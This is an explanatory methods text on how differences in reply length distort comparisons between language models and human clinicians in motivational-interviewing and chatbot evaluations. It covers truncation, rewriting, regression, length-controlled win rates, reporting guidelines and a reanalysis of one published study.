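In *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines*, Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 12 common questions about quitting smoking. Because the answers varied in length, the researchers coded only the first 150 words of each. Two coders marked which of nine features each answer contained, including advice on cravings, empathic language and a follow-up question to keep the user engaged.

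| | Sarah (World Health Organization) | BeFreeGPT | BasicGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words coded | 148 | 138 | 133 |
| Items present | 72% | 50% | 48% |

The chatbots were instructed to write roughly 50 words per reply. This didn't limit the total text the coders saw, which was much longer because the researchers sometimes kept a short conversation going, for example by answering "yes" when the chatbot offered more information. The cut-off did keep the totals close, and the difference of 10 to 15 words is too small to plausibly explain Sarah's lead of more than 20 percentage points.

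The study had no human arm, and the method would work less well with one. A 150-word cut-off would leave a clinician's 30-word reply intact but remove the last 100 words of a model's 250-word reply, which was written to be read in full.

Cutting a reply short can even improve the model's MITI scores. Consider an invented 29-word reply: "It sounds like you've been carrying this on your own for months, and part of you is tired of it. What would it be like to tell your sister?" The full reply would probably count as a complex reflection and a question. A cut after 20 words removes the question, which raises the model's reflection-to-question ratio. A cut after 10 words leaves "It sounds like you've been carrying this on your own," which might count only as a simple reflection. The cut-off point could therefore determine whether the model seems better or worse than a clinician.

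The extra words may also be what is under study. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compares fictional case descriptions that models wrote with and without a structured outline of the patient's thinking. At matched length, the outline still had a large effect on how well the descriptions conveyed the patient's appraisals and coping strategies, but its effect on how well they conveyed threat shrank sharply. The researchers note that shortening the longer descriptions would have removed the threat content, because the additional words were that content.

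A token cap on the model's output is also a cut-off, applied while the model writes, so a low cap can stop a reply mid-sentence. Researchers who need a cut-off should end each reply at the last complete sentence and repeat the analysis with two or three different limits.

### Rewriting replies with the content held constant

Rewriting a reply comes closest to changing only its length. Researchers make a longer or shorter version and have different raters score each version, which shows how much the scores depend on length.

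Two studies outside therapy provide models for controlling length. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) lengthened ten reviews of scientific papers by hand, from about 200–300 words to about 600–850, taking care not to improve them. Participants rated either the original or the longer version, without knowing that the study was about length. *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media* (2019) had online workers shorten 60 tweets to eight different lengths each, then compared every version with the original. Eight lengths are better than two because they can show where extra words stop helping.

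Rewriting a reply to change its length changes other things as well. *RATE* (2024) shows this problem with software that scores texts. A film review that contained typos and began with a vowel scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6, apparently because the rewrite had also fixed the typos. When the model rewrote the text again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowered the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect for this text.

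The same method would work for length. Researchers could lengthen a clinician's reply, shorten that version back to the original length, and compare the two rewritten versions, which would both have the rewriter's style.

Rewriting a reply can make it worse even when its length stays the same. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) reports that when researchers paraphrased AI agents' earlier reasoning, keeping it within 10% of its original length, the number of tasks the agents completed correctly fell from 68 of 69 to 59. A clinician should therefore compare each rewritten therapy reply with the original and reject any that adds or loses meaning.

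Many therapy replies can't be rewritten at another length without changing their content. Expanding "Okay" to 45 words requires new content, and cutting a 45-word reply with a reflection, an affirmation and a question to seven words means dropping some of that content. Rewriting is best suited to replies of perhaps 15 to 60 words, and is of little use for studying the minimal responses that account for much of the length gap.

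### A two-arm design for replayed transcripts

Suppose researchers have 40 recorded MI sessions, four from each of ten clinicians, and want to know whether a model's lead over the clinicians depends on response length. They take a 20-minute segment from each session and have the model rewrite the clinician's turns twice. The two prompts both allow minimal responses and differ only in their length limit. The unrestricted arm has no limit, while the length-matched arm limits each turn to the clinician's word count at that point.

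If a reply in the matched arm exceeds the length limit, the software requests a new one, up to three times, and keeps the last attempt without cutting it. Every reply stays in its arm. The researchers report the average and spread of reply lengths in both arms, along with the number of overruns.

This produces 120 transcripts, including the originals. At least three coders score them with the MITI, and no coder sees two versions of the same session. The researchers report Empathy and Partnership separately, as well as the two reflection measures. Other clinicians, without using the MITI, choose which reply they would prefer the client to receive at a random sample of turns. Their choices help to show whether clinicians prefer the higher-scoring replies, but can't show what the client would have done next.

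The table gives invented averages for Empathy, with the clinicians at 3.4 out of 5 throughout.

| Pattern | Model, unrestricted | Model, length-matched | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.1 | The lead barely depends on length |
| B | 4.2 | 3.4 | The lead depends on the longer replies |
| C | 4.2 | 2.9 | The clinicians do more with few words |
| D | 3.4 | 4.0 | Extra words lower the model's score |
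| E | 3.4 | 2.8 | The model needs more words to do as well |
| F | 2.9 | 2.9 | The model does worse at either length |

The unrestricted column gives the total difference from the clinicians, and the matched column estimates what the difference would be if both wrote at the clinicians' usual lengths. With pattern A, the researchers can rule out length as the main reason for the model's lead, but they can't yet conclude that the model is more skilled. In both arms, it still benefits from answers to questions that only the clinician asked, and in the matched arm it also benefits from the clinician's timing of short and long replies. With pattern D, a clinic could get better scores just by asking the model for shorter replies.

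Pattern B is the hardest to interpret because the scorers may reward length itself, or the model may have used the extra words to add something valuable. To test these explanations, the researchers could ask the clinicians to rewrite a sample of their own turns twice, once at the original length and once at the model's unrestricted length. Both versions would get the same extra thinking time, so that only the length allowed differs. If the longer versions score about 4.2 and the shorter ones stay near 3.4, clinicians gain as much from length as the model does. If the longer versions also score 3.4, the model is probably using the extra words differently from the clinicians. The clinicians' preferences at the sampled turns would then help to show whether those words merit the higher score.

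The researchers also need to decide beforehand how close two scores must be to count as equal. If the differences between paired transcripts have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 40 sessions give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.25 points, or somewhat wider because sessions by the same clinician tend to be alike. A margin of 0.3 points would then be just about workable. With only ten sessions, the interval would be more than twice as wide, and the researchers could easily mistake pattern A for pattern B.

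## Adjusting for length in the analysis

Once researchers have collected ratings, they can't change the length of the replies, but they can estimate how much of the score gap is associated with length. The total difference needs no adjustment. Most of the methods below estimate the difference between replies of equal length, and they can give very different answers from the same data.

### Rates per turn and per 100 words

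A rate divides a count by the amount of talk:

reflections per turn = reflections ÷ turns

reflections per 100 words = 100 × reflections ÷ words

The rate per turn adjusts for the number of turns, not their length. It is useful for live sessions, where one client may exchange 20 messages and another 60. It changes nothing in a replayed transcript, where the number of turns is fixed.

The rate per 100 words adjusts for length, but it is fair only if counts grow in proportion to words, so that someone who talks twice as much makes twice as many reflections. The MITI counts reflections at most once per turn, so the count does not grow in proportion as turns get longer. This is why the model in the invented 60-turn session had a lower rate than the therapist despite making more reflections.

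Rates per word also favour counsellors who say very little. A counsellor who says "okay" 19 times and makes one five-word reflection has used 24 words, which gives 4.2 reflections per 100 words. A colleague who makes 20 reflections of 30 words each gets only 3.3. The rate also falls whenever a counsellor uses 60 words to explain how to avoid an overdose, even if the client badly needs the information.

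Researchers can test whether counts are proportional to the number of words instead of assuming it. If the count grows as the number of words raised to some power *k*, a rate per word is right when *k* is 1, and the raw count is right when *k* is 0. They can estimate *k* by including the logarithm of the number of words as a predictor in a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. A value of 0.3 would mean that doubling the number of words raises the count by about 23%, so dividing by the number of words would overcorrect badly.

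### Comparing replies within length bands

Stratification means sorting replies into bands of similar length, comparing the two sides within each band and averaging the results:

adjusted difference = sum of (weight of band × difference within band)

Each band's weight is usually the proportion of one side's replies that fall in it. Weighting by the clinicians' proportions estimates the gap that would remain if the model's replies had the same distribution of lengths as the clinicians'. The following invented example has 100 turns on each side, scored from 1 to 5.

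| Words in reply | Clinicians' turns | Clinicians' mean | Model's turns | Model's mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 60 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 11–30 | 30 | 3.2 | 18 | 3.4 | +0.2 |
| Over 30 | 10 | 4.1 | 80 | 3.9 | −0.2 |
| All | 100 | 2.57 | 100 | 3.78 | +1.21 |

With the clinicians' weights, the adjusted difference is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.34 points, so most of the model's lead disappears. But 0.30 of those 0.34 points comes from the shortest band, where the model has only two turns. If a rater had scored one of those turns a point lower, the adjusted difference would be almost zero.

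Wide bands also leave some of the length gap in place. In the top band, for example, the clinicians might average 35 words and the model 50. Narrower bands reduce that problem but contain fewer replies. Matching individual replies is the extreme case. If researchers accept only pairs whose lengths differ by up to 20%, a clinician's 7-word turn can match only model replies of 6 to 8 words.

### Regression of the score on source and length

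A regression uses all the replies at once. In its simplest form, it is

score = *a* + *b* × source + *c* × (words − *L*) + error

where source is 1 for the model and 0 for the clinician, and *L* is a reference length that the researchers choose. The slope *c* is the number of points that go with each extra word, and *b* is the equal-length difference. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) uses an equation of this kind to correct an automated judge's scores, with terms for the model, the writing method and the length of the text.

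This equation assumes that each extra word has the same effect at any length and for both language model and clinician replies. Neither assumption is likely to hold in therapy, where going from 7 words to 14 probably matters more than going from 45 to 52. Using the logarithm of the word count allows for this diminishing effect. Adding a term for source × (words − *L*) lets the two sources have different slopes, and *b* then becomes the gap between them at length *L*.

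Replies from the same session resemble one another because they share a client, a topic and a clinician. Jha and colleagues' recorded sessions had a median of 63.5 therapist turns, so 34 sessions contain roughly 2,000 turns, but these provide much less information than 2,000 independent observations. If each session had 60 turns and the correlation between turns in the same session were 0.05, the effective sample size for estimating an average score would be 2,040 ÷ (1 + 59 × 0.05), or about 516. Treating every turn as independent would then make the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be.

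A mixed-effects regression accounts for similarity among replies from the same session by giving each session its own term. Researchers can instead draw whole sessions at random, with replacement, and repeat the analysis hundreds of times to see how much the result varies. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) repeats every step for each resample, including the rescaling of length, which is good practice. Neither method can estimate how much psychiatrists differ if one psychiatrist conducted all the sessions, as in Jha and colleagues' study.

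#### Estimating a judge's bias separately

If an automated judge scored the replies, researchers can have people rate the same replies and regress the difference between the two sets of scores on length. This adjustment removes only the credit that the judge gives longer replies beyond what the human raters give them.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates the method on simulated ratings of requests written by language learners. The requests averaged 31.4 words, with a standard deviation of 9.5, and the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. High agreement between the judge and the human raters had not revealed this bias. If the same slope held from 7 to 45 words, a difference of 38, the gap would grow by 0.92 points. The method depends on the human raters being fair about length, which is doubtful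 unless they are clinicians who know when a short reply is better.

#### Finding the slope with prompts

Another way to estimate the effect of length is to ask a model for replies of different lengths. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer length rose from about 500 characters to 1,900. Scores rose with length for both models, and the researchers used the slope to adjust the scores of ten models.

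The advantage is that the same model answers the same questions at each length. But as the researchers acknowledge, a request for detail changes the content as well as the length, so the slope reflects the effects of both. The adjustment also assumes that the slopes from two models apply to all ten. In a therapy study, a slope from the model's replies would be weak evidence of what clinicians would gain by writing more.

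Adjusting for length with a slope estimated from other data is riskier still. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a length correction for a model that scores text, using text unlike the data used to fit the correction. With the correction, the correlation between scores and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

Sometimes adjusting for length makes almost no difference. *Play Favorites* (2025) examined whether automated judges favour their own answers or those of related models. Adding length to the regression left the estimates virtually unchanged, so length probably didn't explain them. The same result would be reassuring in a therapy study, provided that the model's and clinicians' replies overlap in length.

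### Length-controlled preferences

Some raters choose between two replies instead of scoring each one. Suppose they prefer the model's reply to the clinician's in 80% of pairs, and the model's reply is longer by a similar amount each time. To remove the part of this preference due to length, statisticians first convert the win rate to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. An 80% win rate has log-odds of ln(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39, and an even split has log-odds of 0.

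If length accounts for 1.0 of the 1.39 log-odds, 0.39 remains, and the equal-length win rate is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.39), or about 60%. The same length term would lower a 95% win rate only to about 87%, because a given change in log-odds changes a percentage less when the percentage is near 100.

#### AlpacaEval and style control

The best-known method of this kind comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is an automated test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois and colleagues estimated the probability that the chatbot wins as

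logistic[(θₘ − θ₀) + φ × tanh(*d* ÷ *s*) + (ψₘ − ψ₀) × γₓ]

The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability. The term θₘ − θ₀ is the difference between the chatbot and the baseline apart from length. In the length term, *d* is how much longer the chatbot's answer is, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the effect. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Dropping the length term and averaging over the instructions gives the equal-length win rate.

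Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator and remove its effect. They tested the method by asking models to be concise or detailed. The baseline model's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. After the adjustment, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers may still have trailed because they left out something useful, or because the adjustment was incomplete.

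The adjustment also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Those votes came from people using general chatbots, so the result doesn't show that the method would predict what therapy clients prefer.

Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference worked nearly as well (a correlation of 0.96), but it no longer guaranteed that a model compared with itself would get 50%. Averaging the win rates for longer and shorter answers gave a correlation of 0.95. That average would be especially unstable in therapy comparisons. If the model's reply is longer in 98 of 100 pairs, the other two pairs determine half the result.

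Later in 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced "style control" for Chatbot Arena. The leaderboard already used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS added terms for length, headers, bold type and lists. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists.

LMSYS measured the length difference as a proportion of the two answers' combined length:

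(length A − length B) ÷ (length A + length B)

Dividing the difference in word count between two replies by their combined word count makes a 20-word difference count for much more between replies of 20 and 40 words (0.33) than between replies of 500 and 520 (0.02). For replies of 45 and 7 words, the result is 0.73. This measure suits therapy better than a raw difference.

#### Current practice

Chatbot leaderboards still used this approach in 2025 and 2026, with more terms. LMArena computes its rankings, including those with style control, using the open-source software *Arena-Rank*. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds emojis and emotional tone to the list of style features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. On that leaderboard, answers won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter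 than the other answer and 67% of the time when 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company found in August 2025 that style affected votes about search results differently from votes about ordinary chat, so it went back to unadjusted rankings for search while it studied these effects. If the effect of length differs even between chat and search, a therapy study shouldn't take its length term from a chatbot leaderboard. In May 2026, Arena used the same kind of regression to correct for two other biases, one of them a preference for the answer on the left.

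Researchers who train models still use these measures, often alongside unadjusted ones. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the average length of a model's answers next to its score.

### When few replies are comparable

All these methods need model and clinician replies of similar length. In three-quarters of Jha and colleagues' recorded sessions, the psychiatrist averaged 15.3 words per turn or fewer, while Gemma's and Grok's typical replies were about three times that length. Few replies can be compared directly, so a regression has to extrapolate.

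Suppose clinicians' turns average 7 words and score 2.4 out of 5, while a model's average 45 words and score 3.8. Each extra word is associated with 0.05 more points among the clinicians' turns but only 0.01 among the model's, perhaps because scores have begun to level off at that length. Asterisks in the table mark scores that the regression predicts for the clinicians or the model at lengths where that group has few or no replies.

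| Length of comparison | Clinicians | Model | Model minus clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 words | 2.40 | 3.42* | +1.02 |
| 26 words | 3.35* | 3.61* | +0.26 |
| 45 words | 4.30* | 3.80 | −0.50 |

The model leads by 1.02 points at the clinicians' usual length and trails by 0.50 points at its own. Both results depend on extending a fitted line far beyond the data. A regression with one slope for both sides would give a single figure between these two values, and its confidence interval could be misleadingly narrow.

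The same weakness is harder to see in preference models. If the model's replies are 38 words longer on average, with a standard deviation of 15, Dubois and colleagues' length feature will lie between 0.91 and 1 in about five pairs out of six. Because it barely varies, analysts can't use these data to separate the effect of length from the effect of the source. To stop developers from gaming the test, Dubois and colleagues also added a small penalty on the length term, so that the source terms explain as much of the result as possible. In these therapy data, the penalty would probably leave the equal-length win rate close to the raw one, which could lead readers to conclude wrongly that length hardly mattered.

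Dubois and colleagues worried that the length adjustment could be gamed. To test this, they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty, because the fit attributed the losses to length, and still 12.2% with it. A clinician who mostly says "okay" and speaks at length only when there is something worth saying produces a similar pattern for good reasons. The adjustment would then credit the clinician with equally good long replies at every other moment, even though the data contain no long replies from those moments.

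Before adjusting for length, researchers should plot the lengths of model and clinician replies and count how many replies fall in the range the two groups share. If hardly any do, an estimate of how the groups would compare at equal length is mostly a guess, because the data contain few replies of similar length to compare.

### When difficult moments produce longer replies

Adjusting for length can also create a difference where there was none, because length depends partly on who wrote the reply and may also depend on something else that affects the score, such as how hard the moment is to handle.

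In this invented example, a clinician and a model are equally skilled, and length has no effect on scores. Half the moments are easy and half are hard.

| | Clinician | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy moments | 10 words, score 4 | 40 words, score 4 |
| Hard moments | 40 words, score 3 | 70 words, score 3 |

The clinician and the model both average 3.5, so the total difference is correctly zero. But comparing only 40-word replies matches the clinician's replies at hard moments with the model's at easy ones, and the model seems to lead by a full point. The simple regression gives the same wrong answer. Longer replies score lower for both the clinician and the model, so the regression attributes the lower scores to length and adjusts the model's score upward because its replies are 30 words longer.

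Randomly assigning clients to the model or the clinician wouldn't prevent this, because the difference in length arises after assignment. To reduce the bias, other clinicians can rate how difficult each moment is before they see the replies, and the regression can include those ratings. This removes the bias only if the ratings capture what matters and length also varies for other reasons. Dubois and colleagues could estimate how hard each instruction was from the results of more than 120 models, but a study with one model and one clinician has far less data for such an estimate.

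Other unmeasured factors can push the estimate in the opposite direction. For example, LMSYS notes that explaining step by step may make an answer both longer and better. Clinicians who say more may likewise have taken more care, and adjusting for length would remove some of the credit for that care. LMSYS says its analysis can't rule out such factors and proposes randomised trials of length and formatting.

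### Penalties built into the score

Some researchers subtract points for length, or include brevity as part of a composite score, as Jha and colleagues did with their ranks. The result then depends on how heavily they weight length, and the ratings can't show which weight is right. If a model scores 4.2 with 45 words and clinicians score 3.4 with 7, a penalty of 0.1 points per ten words leaves the model ahead by 0.42, while a penalty of 0.3 puts the clinicians ahead by 0.34.

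*MeditronFO* (2026), which tested models before and after extra medical training, shows that adjusting for length can reverse a result. It adjusts scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, by 1.47 points for every 500 characters above or below 2,000. After training, one model, EuroLLM-22B, scored 3.5 points higher but wrote answers about 2,300 characters longer. With the adjustment, its gain became a loss of 3.3 points. Any rate above about 0.8 points per 500 characters would also have produced a loss. *MeditronFO* reports the raw score, adjusted score and length for every model, so readers can calculate this threshold themselves.

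### Choosing a method and presenting a range

The right method depends on which of the earlier questions the study is meant to answer, and some of them should be answered without adjusting for length.

| What the researchers want to know | Method |
|---|---|
| How the replies compare as written | No adjustment |
| How the two sides would compare under equal conditions | New replies under equal conditions |
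| How densely each side uses a behaviour | Rate per 100 words, alongside the raw count |
| The gap in scores at equal length | Regression with separate slopes, checked against length bands |
| The win rate at equal length | Length-controlled preference model |
| Whether an automated judge over-rewards length | Regression of the gap between judge and human scores on length |
| Whether longer replies help clients | Client outcomes, ideally with length assigned at random |

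For the equal-length questions, one adjusted figure hides too many choices. It is better to decide on a few reasonable analyses before looking at the results and then report them all. They might use the raw word count, its logarithm and the proportional difference, and compare the two sides at both the clinicians' usual length and the model's. The 80% example could appear like this:

| Log-odds due to length | Equal-length win rate |
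|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 80% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 60% |
| 1.39 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 47% |

In the row for 1.39, length would explain the model's entire lead. Readers who doubt the researchers' estimate can judge whether an effect that large is plausible. If the planned analyses gave length terms from 0.5 to 1.5, the researchers might write: "Raters preferred the model's replies in 80% of pairs. Our estimates for replies of equal length range from 47% to 71%, so we can't tell whether the model would still lead. Only 12% of the clinicians' turns were as long as the model's shorter replies."

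## Reporting length and reading published comparisons

A study can meet either of the two main reporting guidelines for this kind of research without stating how long the replies were. Readers often have to work out the lengths themselves, which is sometimes impossible.

### What the guidelines require

A reporting guideline is a checklist of facts that authors should include in an article. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers healthcare studies that develop or evaluate a language model. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) covers studies of chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice. Members of the CHART Collaborative had reviewed 137 such studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic facts such as the date of the queries or the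 number of prompts.

| Fact | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the model's replies | Not required | Not required, but authors must supply all the replies |
| Length limits for the model | Maximum token length, where relevant | No separate item, but authors must supply the prompts |
| Length of the human replies | Not required | Not required |
| Humans' medium, time and instructions | Not required | Not required |

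TRIPOD-LLM also has an item on how the researchers compared the model with humans, and CHART has one on what the comparator was. Authors can complete both by writing "licensed therapists", without saying whether the therapists were speaking, typing or working to a deadline.

CHART is more useful for checking length, because anyone with the model's replies can count the words. But it doesn't require the clinicians' replies, so a reader may be able to measure only the model's. The longer explanation of the checklist, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), does suggest that raters might also be blinded to which replies came from clinicians, and it counts clinicians' responses towards the sample size.

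CHART is also only partly suited to therapy dialogue. It requires authors to define a correct answer against which to judge the chatbot, but a client's remark about his father, for example, has no correct answer. The checklist doesn't apply to randomised trials or to studies that follow patients over time, which are the designs most likely to show whether longer replies help.

Studies don't always report what the guidelines require. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found that none reported its prompts in full and three reported nothing about prompt design. Only one cited a guideline for language model research. Readers of most of these studies couldn't check whether the researchers had told the model to be brief.

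Both groups warn that their checklists are not tools for judging a study's quality. Both plan regular updates, and Gallifant and colleagues invite the public to propose new items. One reasonable proposal would be an item on the length of human and model replies and the conditions under which each side wrote.

### A reporting table

Until then, researchers can add a short table of their own. For example, they might apply the two-arm design described earlier to 40 segments of recorded motivational interviewing sessions, running the model first without a length limit and then with its replies matched in length to the clinicians'.

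| | Clinicians | Model | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per turn: median (middle half) | 6 (1–17) | 41 (33–50) | Shows whether the two sides' lengths overlap |
| Mean words per turn | 12 | 42 | Lets readers estimate total talk |
| Number of turns | 2,200 | 2,200 | Lets readers turn totals into rates |
| Turns without a code | 41% | 2% | Shows how far minimal responses affect the counts |
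| Medium and time | Speech, live session | Text, no time limit | Shows which working conditions differed |
| Length instructions | None | None; minimal responses allowed | Shows whether the researchers caused the gap |
| Empathy as scored | 3.4 | 4.2 | Matters to anyone choosing between the two as they are |
| Empathy at equal length | 3.4 | 3.7 | Shows how much of the lead remains |

The last row needs a note explaining that "equal length" refers to the second run, not a statistical adjustment, and giving the uncertainty. The model's lead was 0.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.05) without a length limit and 0.3 points (0.05 to 0.55) with one. Researchers who have no second run and too little overlap in reply length for a statistical adjustment should write "not estimated" and explain why.

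Most of the table takes little work because software can count words and turns in files the researchers already have. The share of turns without a code requires planning. Coders who keep only a running tally can't reconstruct this share later, so researchers need to ask them beforehand to mark each turn.

### When a paper reports only scores

The most important missing fact is the average reply length on each side, and even a rough figure will do. If the lengths differ by 5%, as in Lamm and colleagues' experiment, length is unlikely to explain much of any difference in scores. If the model wrote several times as much, the reader also needs to know whether the clinicians were speaking or typing, how long they had, and what the researchers told them about length. For scores based on behaviour counts, the number of turns also matters.

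Example exchanges give a first estimate of length, but authors tend to pick striking ones. Gemma wrote 41 times as much as the psychiatrist in Jha and colleagues' exchange about the client's father, but only about six times as much by the medians for all the sessions. Counting every example in the article and its supplements is safer, though the result is only precise enough to tell a twofold gap from a tenfold one.

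Supplements may contain the prompts, the replies or, in Teferra and colleagues' case, the word counts. They followed TRIPOD-LLM, published their code and named the exact model version, so a reader could generate new replies from the same public transcripts and count the words, if OpenAI still offers that version.

A published length may not describe the replies that the researchers compared. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an average therapist utterance length of 103.83, but the table doesn't show whether this is in words or characters. The researchers had also used GPT-4 to expand their collection from 133 dialogues to 598, so the average probably mixes therapists' language with GPT-4's and can't be used as the human side of a length comparison.

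Behaviour counts can reveal something about minimal responses even when the authors don't mention them. If the coders recorded fewer codes than there were turns, some turns must have had no code:

minimum share of turns without a code = 1 − (total codes ÷ turns)

The true share is usually higher, because some turns get two or three codes.

Once readers have recovered what they can, they can decide how much of a model's lead to believe.

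| What the reader can establish | Strongest conclusion about the model's lead |
|---|---|
| Similar lengths and similar conditions | Length is unlikely to explain it |
| Longer model replies, and most of the lead remains at equal length | It doesn't depend mainly on length |
| Longer model replies, no result at equal length | The model's replies scored higher as written |
| Nothing about length | The same, assuming that the model wrote more |

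The assumption in the last row is reasonable because models wrote more in nearly every comparison that measured length. A study in that row is still worth keeping because its scores may accurately reflect how raters judged the replies as presented. No row supports the claim that replies are "better for clients" unless the researchers also measured how clients responded.

### An example: Hu and colleagues

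Hu and colleagues used the MITI to compare their three fine-tuned Chinese models with human counsellors. Two researchers played clients in ten text conversations with each model. For the human counsellors, Hu and colleagues took 30 dialogues from AnnoMI, a public collection of transcribed MI videos, and translated them from English into Chinese.

The article has a completed CHART checklist and also reports several facts about length that the checklist doesn't require. The rows marked with an asterisk in this table are not in the article but can be calculated from its averages.

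| Average | Human counsellors | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per dialogue | 58 | 17 to 19 |
| Words per turn | 24 | 44 to 52 |
| Counsellor's share of all words* | 53% | 77% to 82% |
| Reflections per 100 turns* | 35 | 96 to 107 |
| Questions per 100 turns* | 23 | 82 to 85 |
| Complex reflections per dialogue | 6.1 | 4.3 to 6.0 |
| Complex reflections per 100 turns* | 11 | 24 to 33 |

The models' turns were about twice as long as the counsellors', but their conversations had only about a third as many turns. This matters for one of the main findings, that the models "produced fewer complex reflections" than the counsellors. The finding is true per dialogue, but the models made between two and three times as many complex reflections per turn.

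Hu and colleagues also report that a larger percentage of the counsellors' reflections were complex (37%, against 24% to 31% for the models). This comparison depends on the averaging method, though not on the number of turns. The 37% figure weights every dialogue equally, however few reflections it contains. Dividing all the counsellors' complex reflections by all their reflections gives 30%, about the same as the best model's 31%. The percentages also varied so much between the human dialogues that the 95% confidence interval around 37% runs from roughly 24% to 50%. The evidence that the counsellors were better at complex reflections is therefore weak.

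The models had lower reflection-to-question ratios than the counsellors (1.11 to 1.27, against 1.44) because they asked so many questions. They reflected about once per turn, which is as often as the MITI allows, but they also asked a question in more than four turns out of five.

One model's figure of 107 reflections per 100 turns should be impossible, because the coding rule allows at most one reflection per turn. The coders may not always have applied the rule, or the two averages behind the figure may cover different dialogues. That model's scores look like averages of nine dialogues, although it had ten.

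Hu and colleagues don't report how many turns had no code. Their counts for the human dialogues add up to 42.7 codes in 57.9 turns, so if the coders worked through whole dialogues, at least 26% of the counsellors' turns had none. The models averaged about 2.5 codes or more per turn, so it is impossible to tell from the counts whether any of their turns had none.

The article doesn't report median lengths or scores for replies of equal length. It includes the instruction used in the automatic tests, which sets no length limit, but doesn't make clear whether the models had the same instruction in the conversations the coders scored. Counsellors' turns in the training data averaged 29 words, but the trained models wrote 44 to 52, so the training data would have been a poor guide to the models' reply length.

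The models' global scores were close to the counsellors'. Empathy, for example, averaged 3.8 to 4.0 for the models and 4.1 for the counsellors. Readers cannot tell from the article whether length affected these scores. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the length gap may reflect translation, topic and the difference between speech and text, and that raters might have guessed which dialogues came from a model.

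The choice of human dialogues may matter more than length here. AnnoMI includes demonstrations of poor counselling as well as good, and Hu and colleagues sampled from it at random without reporting how many of each they drew. A few bad sessions would lower the human average and make the models look closer to competent counsellors than they were.

Hu and colleagues conclude that their models approach human counsellors on several motivational interviewing measures but remain weaker at complex reflections. A more cautious reading is that the models received global scores similar to the counsellors' while writing twice as much per turn and asking far more questions. It is unclear whether they were worse at complex reflections.
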